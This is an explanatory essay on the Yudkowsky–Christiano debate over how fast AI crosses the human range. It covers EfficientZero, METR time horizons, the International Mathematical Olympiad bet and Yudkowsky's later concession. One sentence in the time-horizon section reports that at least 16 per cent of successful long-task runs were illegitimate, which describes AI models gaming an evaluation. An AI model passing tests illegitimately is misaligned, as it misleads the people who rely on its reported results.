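In November 2021, Yudkowsky said that the results of a new program, EfficientZero, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind's MuZero, a descendant of AlphaGo, had trained on 200 million. But the two programs had not reached the same level of play, and a fairer comparison by the writer Gwern suggested that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as many frames. Christiano guessed that efficiency had improved about fourfold in one of the two previous years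 and twofold in the other, which would make another fourfold gain nothing unusual. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately.

In the exchange with Christiano and Yudkowsky's colleagues, Yudkowsky conceded that the outcome somewhat favoured Christiano's view, telling him, "You win a Bayes point." He added that nobody had yet measured the gain properly. He also argued that most weeks look uneventful even if AI advances in sudden jumps, so Christiano would win small points most of the time and lose a larger number every year or two. Christiano agreed that his view depended on very powerful AI not coming from a neglected area of the field, the possibility behind Yudkowsky's cheetah analogy.

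### What games leave out

Games are unusually convenient for AI because the rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and a program can practise against itself without limit. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. Running a company or developing a theory of physics provides far slower and less certain feedback, so AI could progress much faster in Go than in such work.

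Game ratings also mix talent with practice. The gap between a beginner and a chess champion includes many years of training, whereas the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in general ability. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence may, for this reason, behave differently from the board games it studied. Chess can't show whether the human range is narrow compared with the distance from a mouse to a person either, because mice can't play it. A better test would need programs that attempt many of the tasks people do, including tasks nobody designed them for.

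## What language models showed, 2020 to 2026

Language models come closer to being such programs. They learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and by doing so they pick up many skills that nobody designed them to have. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write stories, answer questions and produce simple computer code, though not very well.

### What the two men expected in 2021

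Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought GPT-3 was stupid, but they disagreed about what it lacked. In his chat with Christiano on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought it could handle a wide variety of problems but was less smart and less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He expected real understanding to require a large change in design. A week later, in a chat with colleagues, Christiano said he saw no missing "core of generality". He expected larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, to seem like "a kind-of-dumb person" and then improve smoothly to human level.

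Events since then fit Christiano's expectation better. The biggest change came in 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. This change was closer to a new training objective than to a new design. Yudkowsky had hedged, though, by warning that some "weird trick" might work better than he expected.

They also discussed Codex, a new OpenAI model that wrote code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly and was surprisingly capable. Christiano called it a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He forecast "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.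 His forecast earns him little credit because such a wide range is hard to get wrong.

Yudkowsky predicted that the interval between when AI first manages a narrow task and when it passes the best humans would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano offered to bet on how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and expected years rather than decades. The two positions were closer than they sounded. Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed only two hours for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI if it came in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but a couple of years if it resembled the scaling of AlphaGo, and she pointed out that "a couple years is basically what Paul believes."

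### Longer and longer tasks

Coding assistants did improve step by step, but quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this improvement with a measure called the *time horizon*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

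METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days, growing roughly sevenfold each year. METR's earlier estimate, cited in *METR Time Horizons* (2026), was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher admitted early in 2026 that forecasts made only a month before already looked much too conservative.

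Christiano predicted progress this regular, although its acceleration is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The measure does not show where AI falls between the village idiot and Einstein, because a task that takes a professional twelve hours may be impossible for an untrained person, however long they have. The measure also somewhat overstates AI's ability. Metavert reports that at least 16 per cent of the successful runs METR reviewed on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

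At the trend's rate of one doubling every 129 days, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working month of 167 hours would take about 7.4 doublings, or 2.6 years.

### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad gives high-school students six very hard problems to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent at least. Christiano first said 4 per cent, then raised his estimate to 8 per cent after looking through ten years of past problems. He could imagine a very impressive theorem-proving program winning gold in two of those years, and thought it would be tough but possible in four more.

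In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in a post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Some earlier remarks had mentioned a deadline of the end of 2025 instead. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by the post's stricter wording.

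In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Google reported a gold-level result the same month. The prediction market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

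Christiano had also worked out what the result would be worth. A forecaster earns credit according to how much more probability he gave to what happened than his rival did:

- if AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- if it does not: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit of evidence means someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano thought a smaller update would also be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Yudkowsky, after all, had also thought a gold medal unlikely.

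AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was evidence for Yudkowsky's view because he and Christiano disagreed only about the upper part of the range. Christiano had said that a bronze or silver medal would not surprise him. Google DeepMind's AI reached the silver standard in July 2024, and AI reached gold a year later, so it did not stay just below the top for long. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

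Christiano had also cautioned against reading too much into the bet, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The bet therefore hardly tested his view that progress is continuous in crowded fields. It also didn't measure how long AI took to cross the human range, since AI could have won gold by 2025 after either slow or fast progress.

### Yudkowsky's concession

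Later in 2025, an X user wrote that the "village idiot and Einstein" chart, which showed a tiny gap between the two, had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed, writing, "I underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism."

In partial defence, he said he had won a clear bet on this question, almost certainly the Olympiad bet, though he did not name it. He added that the distance had taken up less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. That is about five years, roughly the time from GPT-3 to his reply. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

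Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, welcomed the reply on the forum LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, had understood the 2008 post to be about the vast room above human intelligence, which is claim (a), and asked what evidence had counted against that. Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy and had been thinking of how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next.

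Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He confirmed that his mistake was about how long AI takes to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, not about how much room there is above Einstein. So he gave up claim (c), that AI would cross the human range quickly, but kept claim (a). Nothing in the exchange counts against claim (b), that human brains are nearly alike in design.

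Whether five years is "quick" depends on the comparison. One commenter said that even another ten years, with two theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in AI research, would be "damn close to a vertical curve". Shlegeris replied that while at MIRI he had understood Yudkowsky to mean days, weeks or months, and that many of the group's predictions made sense only on that reading. Five years is about sixty times as long as the month Yudkowsky mentioned in his 2008 book chapter.

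The 7 per cent figure also supports the chart less than it seems to. AI was below the human range for seventy years and inside it for five, a ratio of 14 to 1, but the forecast that Scott Alexander remembered required about 3,650 to 1. Calendar years are also a poor measure of developers' work. Companies spent far more on AI in those five years than researchers had in the previous seventy, so the human range would look very wide if measured in money.

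### The crossing time in mathematics

AI had not matched Einstein when Yudkowsky wrote his reply. An Olympiad gold medal is outstanding for a teenager but well short of what the best living mathematicians achieve. A later result is a better marker for the top of the human range. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

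| Starting point | Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Unit distance conjecture (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 5 years 2 months | 6 years |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1 year 2 months | 2 years |

The estimate of how long AI took to cross the gap varies by four years depending on the starting point, but by only ten months depending on the endpoint. GPT-3 is probably too early a start, because in 2020 it made arithmetic mistakes that most adults would not. GPT-4o is probably too late, since it could already solve many problems that an untrained person could not. For mathematics, three to five years seems a fair estimate.

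That is much shorter than the 49 years in chess or the 30 or more in Go, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021. It is also "years rather than decades", as Christiano predicted. The much older forecast of weeks or days was wrong. Scott Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun. Even starting from GPT-4o, developers needed two years of steadily better models to reach the unit distance result.

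### Uneven abilities

AI is better at mathematics than at most other subjects, and its ability is uneven even within a single kind of work. METR found that among tasks that take a professional between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person with a fixed level of skill would presumably be less uneven. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI does worse on messy tasks than on neatly specified ones.

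*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much a single score can depend on which problems are tested. The model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. It was nearly perfect on ten sets of problems but did poorly on others that people finish faster, including chess puzzles and sudoku. Under one plausible assumption about the kinds of problems missing from the test, its time horizon was 43 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 10 minutes to more than five hours.

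Current AI exceeds the human range on some tasks and may not have reached the bottom of it on others. There is therefore no single date on which AI passed the village idiot or will pass Einstein, and it would have to be placed at many points along the 2008 chart's single line.

### Why the crossing took years

Many readers of the chart expected AI to pass quickly through the human range, and people have proposed several explanations for why it did not. These explanations matter because they lead to different predictions about later AI.

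The simplest explanation is that the range of human ability is wide. On this view, people with similar brains differ greatly in what they can do, as Katja Grace argued, and the inference from (b) to (c) was a mistake from the start. The time AI took to cross the human range in games supports this. But if progress keeps accelerating as METR's figures suggest, AI could cross an equally wide range much faster next time.

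Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, attributes the slowdown in AI progress near human level to how language models are trained. Developers can easily collect text by ordinary people from the internet, so a model that imitates it soon reaches something like ordinary human level. Text that would teach a model to think like a genius is scarce, so he argues that progress beyond ordinary human level needs slow, deliberate research. If he is right, a system that learned in some other way might not slow down there. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, passed the best players within days.

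Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he saw no such slowdown, since time horizons had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it. Ruthenis answered that he was describing a single training run, which takes a model from nothing to roughly human level within months, and that every advance after that needs new ideas from researchers. The two accounts are compatible, because Greenblatt was describing a series of models. But the disproof of Erdős's conjecture counts against any strong version of Ruthenis's view, because nobody had written that proof for a model to copy.

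Another suggestion is that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with massive knowledge. They need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and Go programs likewise improve much less from a thousand games than human players do. If adding knowledge raises performance slowly, AI will improve slowly from idiot to genius, even though the difference in intelligence between the two is small. A critic pointed out that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, because programs can so easily play against themselves. Those programs are also very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data.

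The last explanation is that language models are not the kind of AI the chart was about. If they lack whatever makes humans general, their slow climb is weak evidence about a system that has it, and the fast crossing may still come. This is consistent with what Yudkowsky said about GPT-3 in 2021. It is harder to reconcile with his concession, since he treated GPT-4o and o1 as plausible village idiots and counted the Olympiad result in his own favour. It also means that almost no evidence could count against the forecast, unless its defenders say in advance which AI would count.

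### The growth test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Neither doubling has happened, so the test remains unresolved. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2 per cent for 2025 and 3.1 per cent for 2026. At that pace, world output would grow by only about 13 per cent in four years.

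Scholl concluded that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started, so recent progress could not show whether it would be slow. He added that if takeoff happened soon, from an economy that AI has barely changed, it would look like what Christiano calls fast. This is likely but not certain, because a slow takeoff would still be possible if growth picked up almost immediately. For example, if output grew by 3 per cent in 2026 and then by 10, 30 and 40 per cent, it would double by the end of 2029 (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.30 × 1.40 ≈ 2.06) without doubling in any single year.

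The two men's 2021 remarks about the economy have had mixed results so far. Yudkowsky could imagine a strange period of three months to two years with "half-genius systems running around" that nobody would allow to build houses. Asked what would suggest that Yudkowsky was right, Christiano described a world where "AI looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". AI has settled an 80-year-old mathematical problem while world growth has stayed near 3 per cent, which is close to what Christiano described.

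But Christiano also expected investment in AI to rise to absurd levels, and said that slow growth in the industry would be evidence against him. Yudkowsky agreed that spending more than $50 billion on a single project would look a little more like Christiano's world than his own. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres.
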